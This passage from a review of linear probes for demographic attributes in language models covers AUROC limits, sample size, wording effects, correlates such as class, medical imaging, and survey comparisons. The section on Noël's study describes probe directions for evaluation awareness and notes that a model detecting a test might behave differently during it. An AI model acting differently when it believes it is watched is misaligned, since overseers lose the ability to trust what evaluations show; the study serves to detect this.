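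*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method to control for reasoning step. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from earlier steps work more often, so the paper shuffles the labels only among activations from the same step. In the main layers, all 50 probes still score higher than their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The method only controls for features that the researcher has thought of and recorded, so it may miss some of the many features that correlate with a demographic category.

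### The share of texts that carry a marker

A gender probe might score 1.00 on sentences such as "He is a doctor" and 0.70 on ordinary text from the same model. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, explain this difference by the separation between the groups (s) and the share of texts (α) that contain a demographic marker, such as "he" or "woman".

To define s, let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and let Σ describe how activations vary within each group. Then

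s² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

The best direction for a linear probe is Σ⁻¹Δ, the difference in means corrected for irrelevant variation, such as message length. Along that direction, s is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If s is 8, texts with a marker for "woman" average 4, texts with a marker for "man" average −4, and each group's scores have a standard deviation of 1.

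Texts without a marker score 0 on average, whatever their label. For example, a woman's message asking how to unblock a sink may be labelled "woman", but nothing in it reveals her gender.

Hai and Li derive the AUROC from random pairs of one text labelled "woman" and one labelled "man". There are three cases, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x:

| Pair of texts | How often it occurs | Chance of the right order |
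|---|---|---|
| Both have a marker | α² | Φ(s/√2) |
| Only one has a marker | 2α(1−α) | Φ(s/(2√2)) |
| Neither has a marker | (1−α)² | 1/2 |

The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. When only one text has a marker, the average gap is s/2 instead of s. Multiplying each chance by its frequency and adding them up gives the best AUROC that any linear probe can reach:

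AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

For s = 8, Φ(s/√2) is almost exactly 1 and Φ(s/(2√2)) is about 0.998. If 30% of the texts have a marker, the best AUROC is 0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 0.75. The table shows how the best AUROC depends on s and α.

| Separation s | All texts marked (α = 1) | 30% marked (α = 0.3) | 10% marked (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
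| 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The bottom row describes a single model in which the groups are always equally far apart. Its score drops from 1.00 to 0.59 only because fewer of the texts reveal anything about the group. This may partly explain why probes do so well on dialogues written to state a gender and so much worse on real conversations.

In the first column, where every text has a marker, the score is above 0.997 for any separation of 4 or more, so a near-perfect score can't show which of two models separates the groups better. Hai and Li prove that if unmarked texts lie exactly midway between the groups, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can score higher than the law predicts.

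The theory also covers activations that lie on a curved surface. In that case, a linear probe responds to the straight-line distance between the groups. This distance has an upper limit, however far apart the groups are along the surface, just as a straight tunnel between two cities can't be longer than the Earth's diameter. In language models, Hai and Li could measure curvature only roughly, and they treat it as a small correction.

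### When finding nothing means nothing

A low score can mean that the model barely represents the category, or that the test was too small to detect the representation. Hai and Li calculate how large α must be for a test of a given size to detect anything.

Take 300 held-out texts, 150 for each label. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

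σ₀ = √((150 + 150 + 1) / (12 × 150 × 150)) ≈ 0.033

At a 5% false-alarm rate, an AUROC counts as a detection only if it is above 0.5 + 1.645σ₀, or about 0.555. To pass that test 80% of the time, a probe needs an expected AUROC of about 0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842)σ₀, or 0.583. For s = 8, the law gives this value when α, the share of texts with a marker, is about 0.087, which is about 26 of the 300 texts. If only ten texts have a marker, the test will usually find nothing, even though the model separates the groups almost perfectly when a marker is present.

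The required sample grows quickly as markers become rarer. With the same error rates and separation, an auditor needs about 230 texts if 10% have a marker and about 5,300 if 2% do. These are minimums because they assume the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, probes trained on limited data needed a share of marked texts 2 to 2.5 times higher than the theoretical threshold.

Hai and Li also give a shorter formula for the threshold with n texts, 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842) / (s√n), but it applies only to small separations. For s = 8 and 300 texts, it gives 0.037, less than half the value from the full law, so an auditor who relied on it would collect too few texts.

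A probe can also appear to detect demographic information where there is none. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random noise to
measure how often this happened. Like many researchers, they had split each dataset into training and test parts in five different ways. The five results weren't independent, because they all came from the same texts. Treating them as independent produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%, so Hai and Li required scores to exceed 0.5 by a larger margin.

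### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the law on four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of gender, race, religion and age, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker, such as "man" and "woman" in a sentence about someone's job. They also wrote 680 sentences with "person" or "individual" in place of the marker, and labeled them at random.

When every sentence had a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000, although the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40. When 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted maximum of 0.75. Across nine shares of marked sentences, the law's predictions were off by an average of 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, gender in BERT. Hai and Li estimated s only from the marked sentences and did not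 adjust it to fit these results.

The agreement between the predicted curve and the measurements mostly confirms the effect of α, because the curve barely depends on the separation s when s is above 6.6. Almost any large estimate of s would have fitted about as well. The estimates also depend on how the sentences are worded. When a language model paraphrased the sentences but kept the markers, the separations fell by about half. For gender in Qwen, s fell from 8.3 to 2.8, although the AUROC was still 0.984.

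The probes may also have detected little more than the marker words. In the two models where Hai and Li tested every layer, the best layer for the mixed sentences was often the first or second, where activations still mostly reflect individual words. Kernel and neural-network probes usually did worse than linear ones, as one would expect if texts without markers cause most of the difficulty.

The law rests on several assumptions:

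- Scores within each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread.
- Unmarked texts lie midway between the groups. This was roughly true for 22 of the 24 combinations.
- Each text either has a marker or has none, with nothing in between.
- Unmarked texts carry no information about the label.

The last assumption, that unmarked sentences have random labels, is the least realistic, because labels in natural text often follow stereotypes. Hai and Li applied their gender probe, trained only on marked sentences, to unmarked sentences about stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and stereotypically female ones, such as nurse. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. This didn't affect their main results because they had labelled the unmarked sentences at random. When they made those labels match the job stereotypes more often than chance, the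 score stayed between about 0.64 and 0.69 as markers became rare, instead of falling towards 0.5.

An auditor can't find α just by counting words like "he" and "woman". Whether "nurse" counts as a marker depends on whether the label records self-identification or what readers would assume. The choice of label therefore affects the share of informative texts, and so the highest score a probe could reach.

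### How the wording of a contrast changes the direction

Difference-in-means directions depend on the two sets of texts that a researcher compares. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording of those texts matters. The directions were meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested, not to identify a demographic trait. A model that detects a test might behave differently during it.

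Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary-use one gave 36 pairs, and each pair produced one direction. The tasks after the introductions were identical, so only the wording of the introductions could make the directions differ. The study covered ten models from four families.

Noël compared directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average cosine was 0.9995 for two directions from the same wording but different tasks, and 0.3749, equivalent to an angle of about 68 degrees, for two from different wordings. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and nearly all the rest was specific to one of the two introductions.

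The cosine of 0.9995 is high partly because every task had the same introduction, which made the texts uniform. In data from an earlier study with more varied texts, directions from separate halves had a cosine of 0.931. The choice of examples therefore affects the direction more in some datasets than in Noël's.

The wording also changed whether larger models scored higher or lower. One test introduction described a trial monitored by an oversight team. When Noël contrasted it with an introduction about an agent halfway through a job for a user, larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher (a correlation of 0.94 between score and the logarithm of model size), but they scored lower when the contrast was with a private everyday chat (−0.82). Across all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive for 21 and negative for 15. A correlation over four models is normally weak evidence, but the trend for each wording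 was largely the same when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items.

Noël estimates that differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding test items would hardly improve the comparison, because different wordings rank the models differently. Noël instead recommends using more wordings, about nine even on favourable assumptions. These estimates come from only four models. In two other model families, differences between models also accounted for a small share of the variance, but the exact figures were quite different.

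Noël also ran a version of Hewitt and Liang's control, randomly swapping the labels within each pair of texts, which should produce a meaningless direction. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the scores an earlier study published for real ones. The scoring method takes the best result from all the layers, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

### Does the same hold for gender or race?

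Noël's result plausibly applies to demographic probes too, though this is an inference. Researchers build many gender, race and political directions in the same way, from contrasts that also carry extra content. For example, "I'm a woman" and "I'm a mum of two" both indicate a woman, but the second also brings in children and family life. Researchers have also found race subspaces that fail to transfer from one prompt to another.

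But "being tested" is a vaguer idea than "woman", and Noël's introductions were whole paragraphs that differed in many ways, so contrasts that swap a single word might produce more similar directions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's gender probes also transferred to first names, so the directions for stated gender and for names must have something in common.

A probe trained on one wording can transfer very well to another even if its direction is mostly different from the one that the new wording would have produced. Suppose that, in the new wording, the men's and women's names are eight standard deviations apart along their own best direction, that activations vary equally in every direction, and that the probe's direction has a cosine of only 0.37 with that best direction. Along the probe's direction, the two groups are still 0.37 × 8, or about 3, standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC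 of Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98. The difference between the directions would matter more to someone who wanted to remove gender from a model, because removing one direction could leave most of the other in place.

Researchers could test the effect of wording directly with little effort. They could express the same gender contrast in ten ways, build a direction from each, and publish all the scores and the cosines between the directions.

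### Personas and the idea of a fixed direction

The system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a chatbot, can also change how directions relate to one another. *Persona Perspectives* compares models told to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican" with models given no such instruction. For each condition, it builds 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, such as good–bad and feminine–masculine, and measures where 9,493 common words fall on them.

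In Llama 3.1 8B without a system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The gender axis changed less. The conservative persona weakly linked "masculine" with "strong", and the liberal persona weakly linked "feminine" with "us" as opposed to "them". Eight models changed in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their patterns.

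These results count against the idea that a political direction has a fixed meaning. But each comparison uses different axes under the same persona, so the results don't show how far any single axis rotated between the personas. Much also stayed the same. For example, "lawyer" remained close to "attorney" under both personas.

The study then tested fixed probes for truth and morality, trained on uncontroversial statements without a persona. The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial statements under both personas, apart from one truth probe whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. The persona had a larger effect on controversial statements. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

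The probes' weights were the same in both cases, so the persona must have changed the activations. A reading can therefore depend on whose view the model is expressing, as well as on the statement. The probes may still have worked. If the model is playing a conservative, a high reading for "acceptable" may correctly reflect what that character would say.

The study did not test probes for a user's gender or party in this way, but its results suggest that such probes might keep working on users who state their identity and become less reliable on users who give mixed cues. An auditor who trains a party probe without a system prompt and then applies it to a chatbot with a partisan persona could not tell whether an unexpected reading came from the user or the persona. The auditor could find out by applying the probe to the same user messages with and without the persona.

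## Separating a category from its correlates

A probe can rank two groups perfectly and still measure something besides the difference between them. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two scores. Let T be 1 for texts with the target label and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 for texts with some correlated attribute and 0 for the rest. The scores are

s₁ = T,  s₂ = T + αN

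where α lies between 0 and 1. On s₂, every text with the target label scores at least 1, and every other text scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ moves when N changes and T does not.

The table applies this to an example in which the target is being Black rather than White, the correlate is being working-class, and α is 0.6.

| What the text conveys about the user | s₁ | s₂ |
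|---|---|---|
| Black, working-class | 1 | 1.6 |
| Black, middle-class | 1 | 1 |
| White, working-class | 0 | 0.6 |
| White, middle-class | 0 | 0 |

An auditor can't tell these scores apart by checking how well they separate Black users from White ones. But if a chatbot recommends cheaper universities to working-class users of either race, s₂ will make the advice look more closely tied to race than it is. Training the probe on random labels, the usual control for an overly flexible probe, does not reveal the problem, because class helps predict the real race labels but not the random ones.

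### Names that signal both race and class

Researchers often use names to signal race in experiments with employers and in tests of language models. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 US residents judged people by their names. On average, respondents expected people with Black names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and expected people with Hispanic names to have the least of both. In one survey that also stated the person's education, respondents still put Black names in a lower class than White names, even when both people had an Ivy League degree, although that gap was much smaller.

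Trying to separate race from class by choosing Black names with middle-class associations can weaken the racial cue. Gaddis (2017) found in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Jalen and Nia, for example, were weaker signals of race than DaShawn and Tanisha.

People may not always act on these associations. Butler and Homola used an audit experiment to test whether people react to names because of race alone, and Crabtree and colleagues cite the study as evidence that class signals did not influence the participants. The two findings are compatible because someone can link a name to a class in a survey and still ignore class when deciding how to treat a person.

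Language models differ widely in how strongly they associate Black-coded names with lower status. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models rated a set of names, and all four identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in status, Qwen rated none of them that way, and people rated 56% of them that way. A race direction built from names might therefore include much class information in one model and very little in another, even if both probes had the same AUROC.

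An association between names and status is also weak evidence about a model's decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) treats a model that matches a surname to an elite university as showing only an association. Switching from names to another cue changes the correlates but does not remove them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

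### Equally accurate probes that respond differently

Klein measured how much probes with the same accuracy can differ in their response to a correlate. For each of four pairs of target and correlate in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Klein trained 70 linear probes that varied in recipe, settings and layer. In the main condition, the correlate matched the target in 90% of the training texts. In the biographies, for example, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, which is close to the 85% and 91% in the original dataset.

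Klein then edited test texts to change only the correlate. For the biographies, a language model changed only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. Two language-model judges, one of them the same model that made the edits, then compared each pair of texts, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. Sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score divided by the difference between the average scores of the two target groups. A value of 0 means that the edits have no net effect, and 1 means that changing the person's gender moves the score as far as changing their occupation from nurse to surgeon.

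| Texts | Target | Correlate | Best AUROC (Qwen) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

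The ranges include only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's. For the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes qualified. Among those 65, changing the person's gender moved the occupation score by 9% of the surgeon–nurse gap in one probe and by 42% in another. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by only 1% to 6%.

A probe's AUROC did not reliably indicate how sensitive the probe was. The rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the four settings.

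In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. But when Klein built training samples in which each went with negative opinions 90% of the time, the probes became more sensitive to first-person words than to negation. The training sample created this sensitivity, since first-person words have no natural connection with the target.

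In the biographies, occupation is the target and gender is the correlate, the reverse of a demographic probe. Because correlation is symmetric, a gender probe trained on the same biographies would probably respond to occupation, although Klein did not train one.

### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

A gender probe can use occupation even when the gendered words in a text are enough for a perfect score. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for max-margin classifiers, which choose the direction that leaves the widest gap between the closest members of the two groups. Logistic regression approaches the same direction if trained for long enough on groups that a linear classifier can separate.

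In the invented data below, the gender value alone separates the women from the men. The last column is the sum of the two values, divided by √2 to keep the scores on the same scale.

| Person | Gender value | Occupation value | Score from gender alone | Score from the widest-gap direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Woman, surgeon | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man, surgeon | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
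| Man, nurse | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

On gender alone, the closest woman and man are 2 apart. Including occupation widens the gap to 2.83, so the probe uses it too, even though gender alone already classified everyone correctly. This happens because the woman and the man with the weakest gender signals, who are the hardest to classify, have stereotypical jobs. Changing the female nurse's job to surgeon while leaving her gender value at 1 would lower her score from 1.41 to 0, the boundary between "woman" and "man".

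Kumar and colleagues also tested using such a probe to remove a category. They trained one classifier to detect a tweet's sentiment without using the author's race, and another to detect, without using the author's gender, whether a tweet mentions another user. They then repeatedly trained a race or gender probe on the classifier's internal representation and removed the direction it found. Whenever race or gender was correlated in the sample with the label the classifier predicted, its accuracy fell below 60%, where 50% is guessing. Ideally, accuracy would not have changed. The sentiment classifier had not relied on race, so a drop like this does not prove that a classifier relied on the removed category.

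### What balanced data and erasure repaired

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on data in which the correlate is unrelated to the target, such as biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. When Klein did this, the net effect of the edits mostly disappeared. For the most accurate probes, it was at most 0.08 of the gap in the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews.

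In the restaurant reviews, some Qwen probes still moved by up to 0.28. The food and service directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, and balancing the sample does not separate directions that overlap inside the model. Race and class directions might overlap in the same way, and balanced data would then only partly separate them.

Klein also tried erasure on the unbalanced data. For the biographies, Klein found the average difference between men and women separately among surgeons and among nurses, removed those directions from the activations, and trained a probe on what was left. Erasure reduced the effect of the gender edits from 0.22 to 0.07 in Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.07 in Gemma, with almost no loss of AUROC. In the restaurant reviews, the effect of food fell from 0.83 to 0.34 in Qwen. Comparing men and women within each occupation helps keep occupation out of the removed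 directions, a safeguard missing from the procedure that Kumar and colleagues tested.

An auditor with labels for the correlate can also choose among existing probes by testing them only on texts that break the usual pattern, in this case those about female surgeons and male nurses. Choosing a standard probe this way, instead of by overall AUROC, lowered the gender effect in Qwen from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced AUROC by only 0.001.

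These methods work only for correlates that someone has named and labelled. The probe for "White" that pointed towards Russian words might have passed a check for class. The edits are imperfect too. When Klein deliberately left inconsistent gender cues in some of the edited biographies, both judges still accepted 18% of those biographies.

### A gender probe that responds to emojis

*What gives you away*, the replication of the dashboard probes on a small Llama model, tests how probes for user attributes respond to single edits to a message. It starts with 48 neutral messages on topics such as cooking and travel and changes one feature at a time, for example by adding an emoji, slang or a statement about the user, to produce 520 pairs of messages.

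Emojis moved the gender score more than any other kind of edit. On a scale that compares each kind of edit with random edits, the effect of emojis was 23.4, compared with 14.2 for explicit self-disclosure. A single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Emojis also affected the gender score in three larger models, although in two of them the effect was less than half as large on this scale.

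The self-disclosure figure is an average, and some of the statements probably concerned age, work or money, so the comparison does not show that an emoji counts for more than "I'm a woman". Emoji edits moved the log-odds by 0.62 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%. The phrase "As a mum of three" moved them by about 2.75, enough to raise it from 50% to 94%. But the probe started at 94% "male" for a neutral question, so this phrase only brought it to 50%.

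If this probe's output changes during a conversation, an auditor cannot assume that the user has revealed their gender, because the user may only have added a smiley.

### Race in medical images

With text, an auditor can at least draw up a list of likely correlates. Medical images are a harder case, because radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray and so have little idea what a network might be detecting. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained image networks to predict the race that patients had reported. On chest X-rays from datasets that the networks had not trained on, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99. The researchers defined race as a social, political and legal construct, so they did not assume that the networks had found a biological essence. They tested several explanations:

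| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone | 0.61, against 0.81 for the mammograms |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | Predict race from all of these | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray and use the rest | 0.94 to 0.96 for Black patients |

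None of these came close to explaining the result. The networks still performed well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays. In most cases, they performed almost as well on one-ninth of an image as on the whole image.

Ruling out explanations in this way does not show that a network detects race itself. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and they could test only the features they had thought of. They also write that medical models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments did not measure such use.

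Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined that claim in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations, which amounts to a linear probe. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. They repeated the test on a network trained only on ordinary photographs and got nearly the same result, 0.77 to 0.79. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The disease network's score is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from training to detect disease.

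Glocker and colleagues conclude that a network can use race only if race is decodable from it, but that a network may not use race even when it is decodable. They found no strong evidence that the disease-detection networks used race, though they caution that their methods could miss weak effects. Some performance gaps between racial groups disappeared after they adjusted the test data for age and disease rates, but the networks remained worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients.

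Later research points more to how hospitals produce the images. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological confounders, including differences in how staff take the images. For heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks responded most to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts.

Researchers still disagree about how often diagnostic networks use race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links the demographic information in disease networks to unequal performance across groups, and the heart study calls such information a likely cause of bias. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) shows that Alzheimer's classifiers can learn race and sex as shortcuts when researchers deliberately train them on unbalanced data, though the evidence for race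 is limited because there were few Black subjects. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) conclude from earlier evidence that ordinary chest X-ray networks use race as a shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all.

Sutariya and Petersen's experiment shows that making race less decodable does not necessarily make a network fairer. On images from an outside dataset, blacking out everything except the area around the lungs lowered the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.566. It also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696, and the average gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUROC for race less, to 0.593, but it barely changed the AUROC for diagnosis and slightly narrowed the gap.

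It can be hard to decide whether a feature is a confounder, even when it comes from the equipment. In a hypothetical hospital, Black patients more often arrive seriously ill because they could not afford earlier care, and staff X-ray the sickest patients with a portable machine. A researcher who wants to study bodies would treat the machine's traces in the image as contamination, while one who defines race by social position would treat them as evidence of the unequal treatment that makes up the category.

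### When removing a correlate removes the category

Klein's method assumes that the target and the correlate are different things. This is reasonable for food and service, since a restaurant can have good food and slow waiters. With race, whether a feature is a correlate or part of the category itself depends on which account of race one accepts. The table gives a rough classification of features under three of the accounts that philosophers and social scientists have proposed.

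| Feature | Race as ancestry | Race as social position (Haslanger) | Race as a bundle of elements (Sen and Wasow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Correlate | Correlate | Constituent |
| Living in a poor neighbourhood | Correlate | Constituent, if segregation keeps her there | Constituent |
| Low income | Correlate | Constituent, if it results from discrimination | Constituent |

An auditor who trains a race probe to ignore dialect makes it a better measure if race is defined by ancestry, but a worse one if race is a bundle of traits that includes dialect. On the bundle account, also removing neighbourhood, income, schools and names would leave almost nothing to measure. On the ancestry account, the probe might then do no better than guessing, because most texts contain little other evidence of ancestry.

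Whether emoji use is part of gender or only a correlate also depends on what the label stands for. If it stands for how users describe themselves, emoji use is only a correlate. But someone who counts gendered habits of expression as part of gender could regard the probe's response to emojis as partly correct.

Crabtree and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about names that suggest both race and class. Some researchers see the class signal as a fault and look for names that convey race alone. For others it is "a feature, not a bug", because people may discriminate against Black people partly by assuming they are poorer. If so, adjusting for class removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

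A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. An employer calls back 12% of the applicants he thinks are middle-class and 6% of those he thinks are working-class, and he has no other preference. But he thinks 80% of applicants with White names are middle-class and only 40% of those with Black names, even though their CVs are identical except for the names. He therefore calls back 108 of every 1,000 applicants with White names and 84 of every 1,000 with Black names. A researcher who compares applicants within each perceived class would find no gap, even though applicants with Black names get 24 fewer callbacks per 1,000 because of their names.

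The same error can occur with a probe. A hiring model might treat applicants with Black names as working-class and therefore rank them lower. If an auditor removed the class component from the race direction and found that the remaining direction had no effect on the rankings, they could wrongly report that race made no difference.

An auditor can safely remove the influence of message length and the use of negation, because no serious account of race includes either. The dispute over what belongs to a category is mainly about features that people use to classify one another or that result from how people treat those they have classified.

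### Fixing the account in advance

One reply is that the auditor can settle the matter before she trains a probe. She can state which account of race she is using, list the constituents and correlates it implies, and apply Klein's checks only to the correlates. This is good practice because it turns a vague claim about race into a specific one that another team can test, and it stops her from reclassifying a feature after seeing the results.

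The choice of account can still decide the outcome, even when auditors follow their plans. An auditor who counts perceived class as part of race would report that the invented employer's Black applicants lose 24 callbacks per 1,000, while one who counts it as a correlate would report no loss. A company that wanted a favourable audit could commit in advance to the account that produces one. The auditor therefore has to justify her account by the question she wants to answer. If she wants to know whether having a Black name reduces applicants' callbacks, she should include the effect of the assumptions employers draw from the name, but if she wants to know why it does, she needs to measure class separately.

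Stating an account also doesn't guarantee that suitable texts exist. *AgentFairBench* notes that separating race from status would require names that differ in perceived race but not in perceived status, and Gaddis's results suggest that such names are weaker signals of race. Klein had a similar problem in an additional experiment on toxic comments, which replaced words for Muslims or LGBTQ people with words for Christians or straight people. The judges accepted 93% of the gender edits to the biographies but only 13% of these replacements. They rejected the rest mostly because changing the group also changed what the comment claimed. For example, a comment accusing a baker of discriminating against a gay couple makes a different and stranger accusation if the couple is straight.

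A model's activations need not match the auditor's account of race. The model learned from text whose writers used "Black" and "White" in many senses, and its directions for race and class may overlap. This is a practical form of the modularity problem, because the auditor may want to change race while holding class fixed, but the model may have no direction that does so.

Crabtree and colleagues suggest an experimental design that avoids some of these problems, in which researchers combine each name with a separate signal of class, such as a degree, and report the effect of the name at each level of class. An auditor could do something similar by training one race probe on data that preserves the correlation with class and another on balanced data. If both probes lead to the same conclusion about a model, the disagreement over whether class is part of race does not affect that audit. If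 the conclusions differ, she can publish both and state which account of race each one is based on.

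## Comparing probe readings with surveys and with model behaviour

Researchers have checked some probe readings against outside data, such as workforce statistics, surveys of stereotypes and legislators' voting scores. These checks show whether a reading rises with the outside measure, but not whether the model represents many groups in the right relation to one another, or whether its answers depend on how it represents them.

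*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tests whether a probe can decode a model's information about groups, whether the model uses that information, and whether it is faithful, meaning that groups with similar real opinions lie close together in the activations. Robbani finds that a model can have any of these properties to a high degree and another hardly at all.

### Comparing two sets of distances

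Survey answers and activations are too different to compare directly. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares them indirectly. It measures the distance between every pair of groups in the survey answers and again in the activations, then checks whether the two sets of distances are similar.

Robbani compares two groups' survey answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one group's answers into the other's. Suppose one group splits 60%, 30% and 10% between three ordered answers, and another splits 40%, 30% and 30%. Moving 20% of the first group's answers by two steps makes the groups identical, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Averaging over many questions gives one distance per pair of groups. The distance between two groups in the model is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their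 activations.

The table shows invented distances for three groups, with two places in the model where a researcher might read the activations.

| Pair of groups | Survey | Location A | Location B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats and older Democrats | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

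Fidelity is the Spearman correlation between the survey's distances and the model's, so it depends only on the order of the distances. The distances at location A are in the same order as the survey's, so fidelity there is 1. At location B, young Democrats are closest to older Republicans, and fidelity is −0.5. A probe might still identify all three groups perfectly at B, because each has its own activation, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model's distances are in the same order as the survey's.

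Three groups are too few to test whether a probe ranks groups in the same order as a survey, since a random order would match the survey one time in six. Thirty groups give 435 pairs whose order can be compared.

### 169 groups and 1,089 locations

Robbani took the survey answers from 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The data follow the format of OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) to compare models' opinions with those of 60 US groups. Each of Robbani's 169 groups combines two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. A group needed at least 30 respondents, and the median group had 132.

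Robbani gave the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B short descriptions of a respondent, each in four wordings. One description, for example, said that the person was a Democrat aged 30 to 49. Robbani recorded the activations at 1,089 locations: 33 points along the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and the 32 small neural networks in the layers.

Picking the best match from 1,024 heads inflates the result. When Robbani shuffled the groups in the survey data, which removes any real relationship, the best head could still reach a fidelity of 0.34 to 0.46 by chance. With the unshuffled data, the best head scored higher than this for all six combinations of attributes. To estimate how much higher, Robbani chose the best head using three of the wordings and scored it on the fourth, or chose it using half of the groups and scored it on the other half. For age and party, this lowered the fidelity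 from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

The second column below gives these corrected figures. The other two columns come from tests of whether the model uses the information.

| Attributes combined | Fidelity of the best head, corrected | Effect of swapping the identity, as a share of the model's error | p-value for replacing layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
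| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
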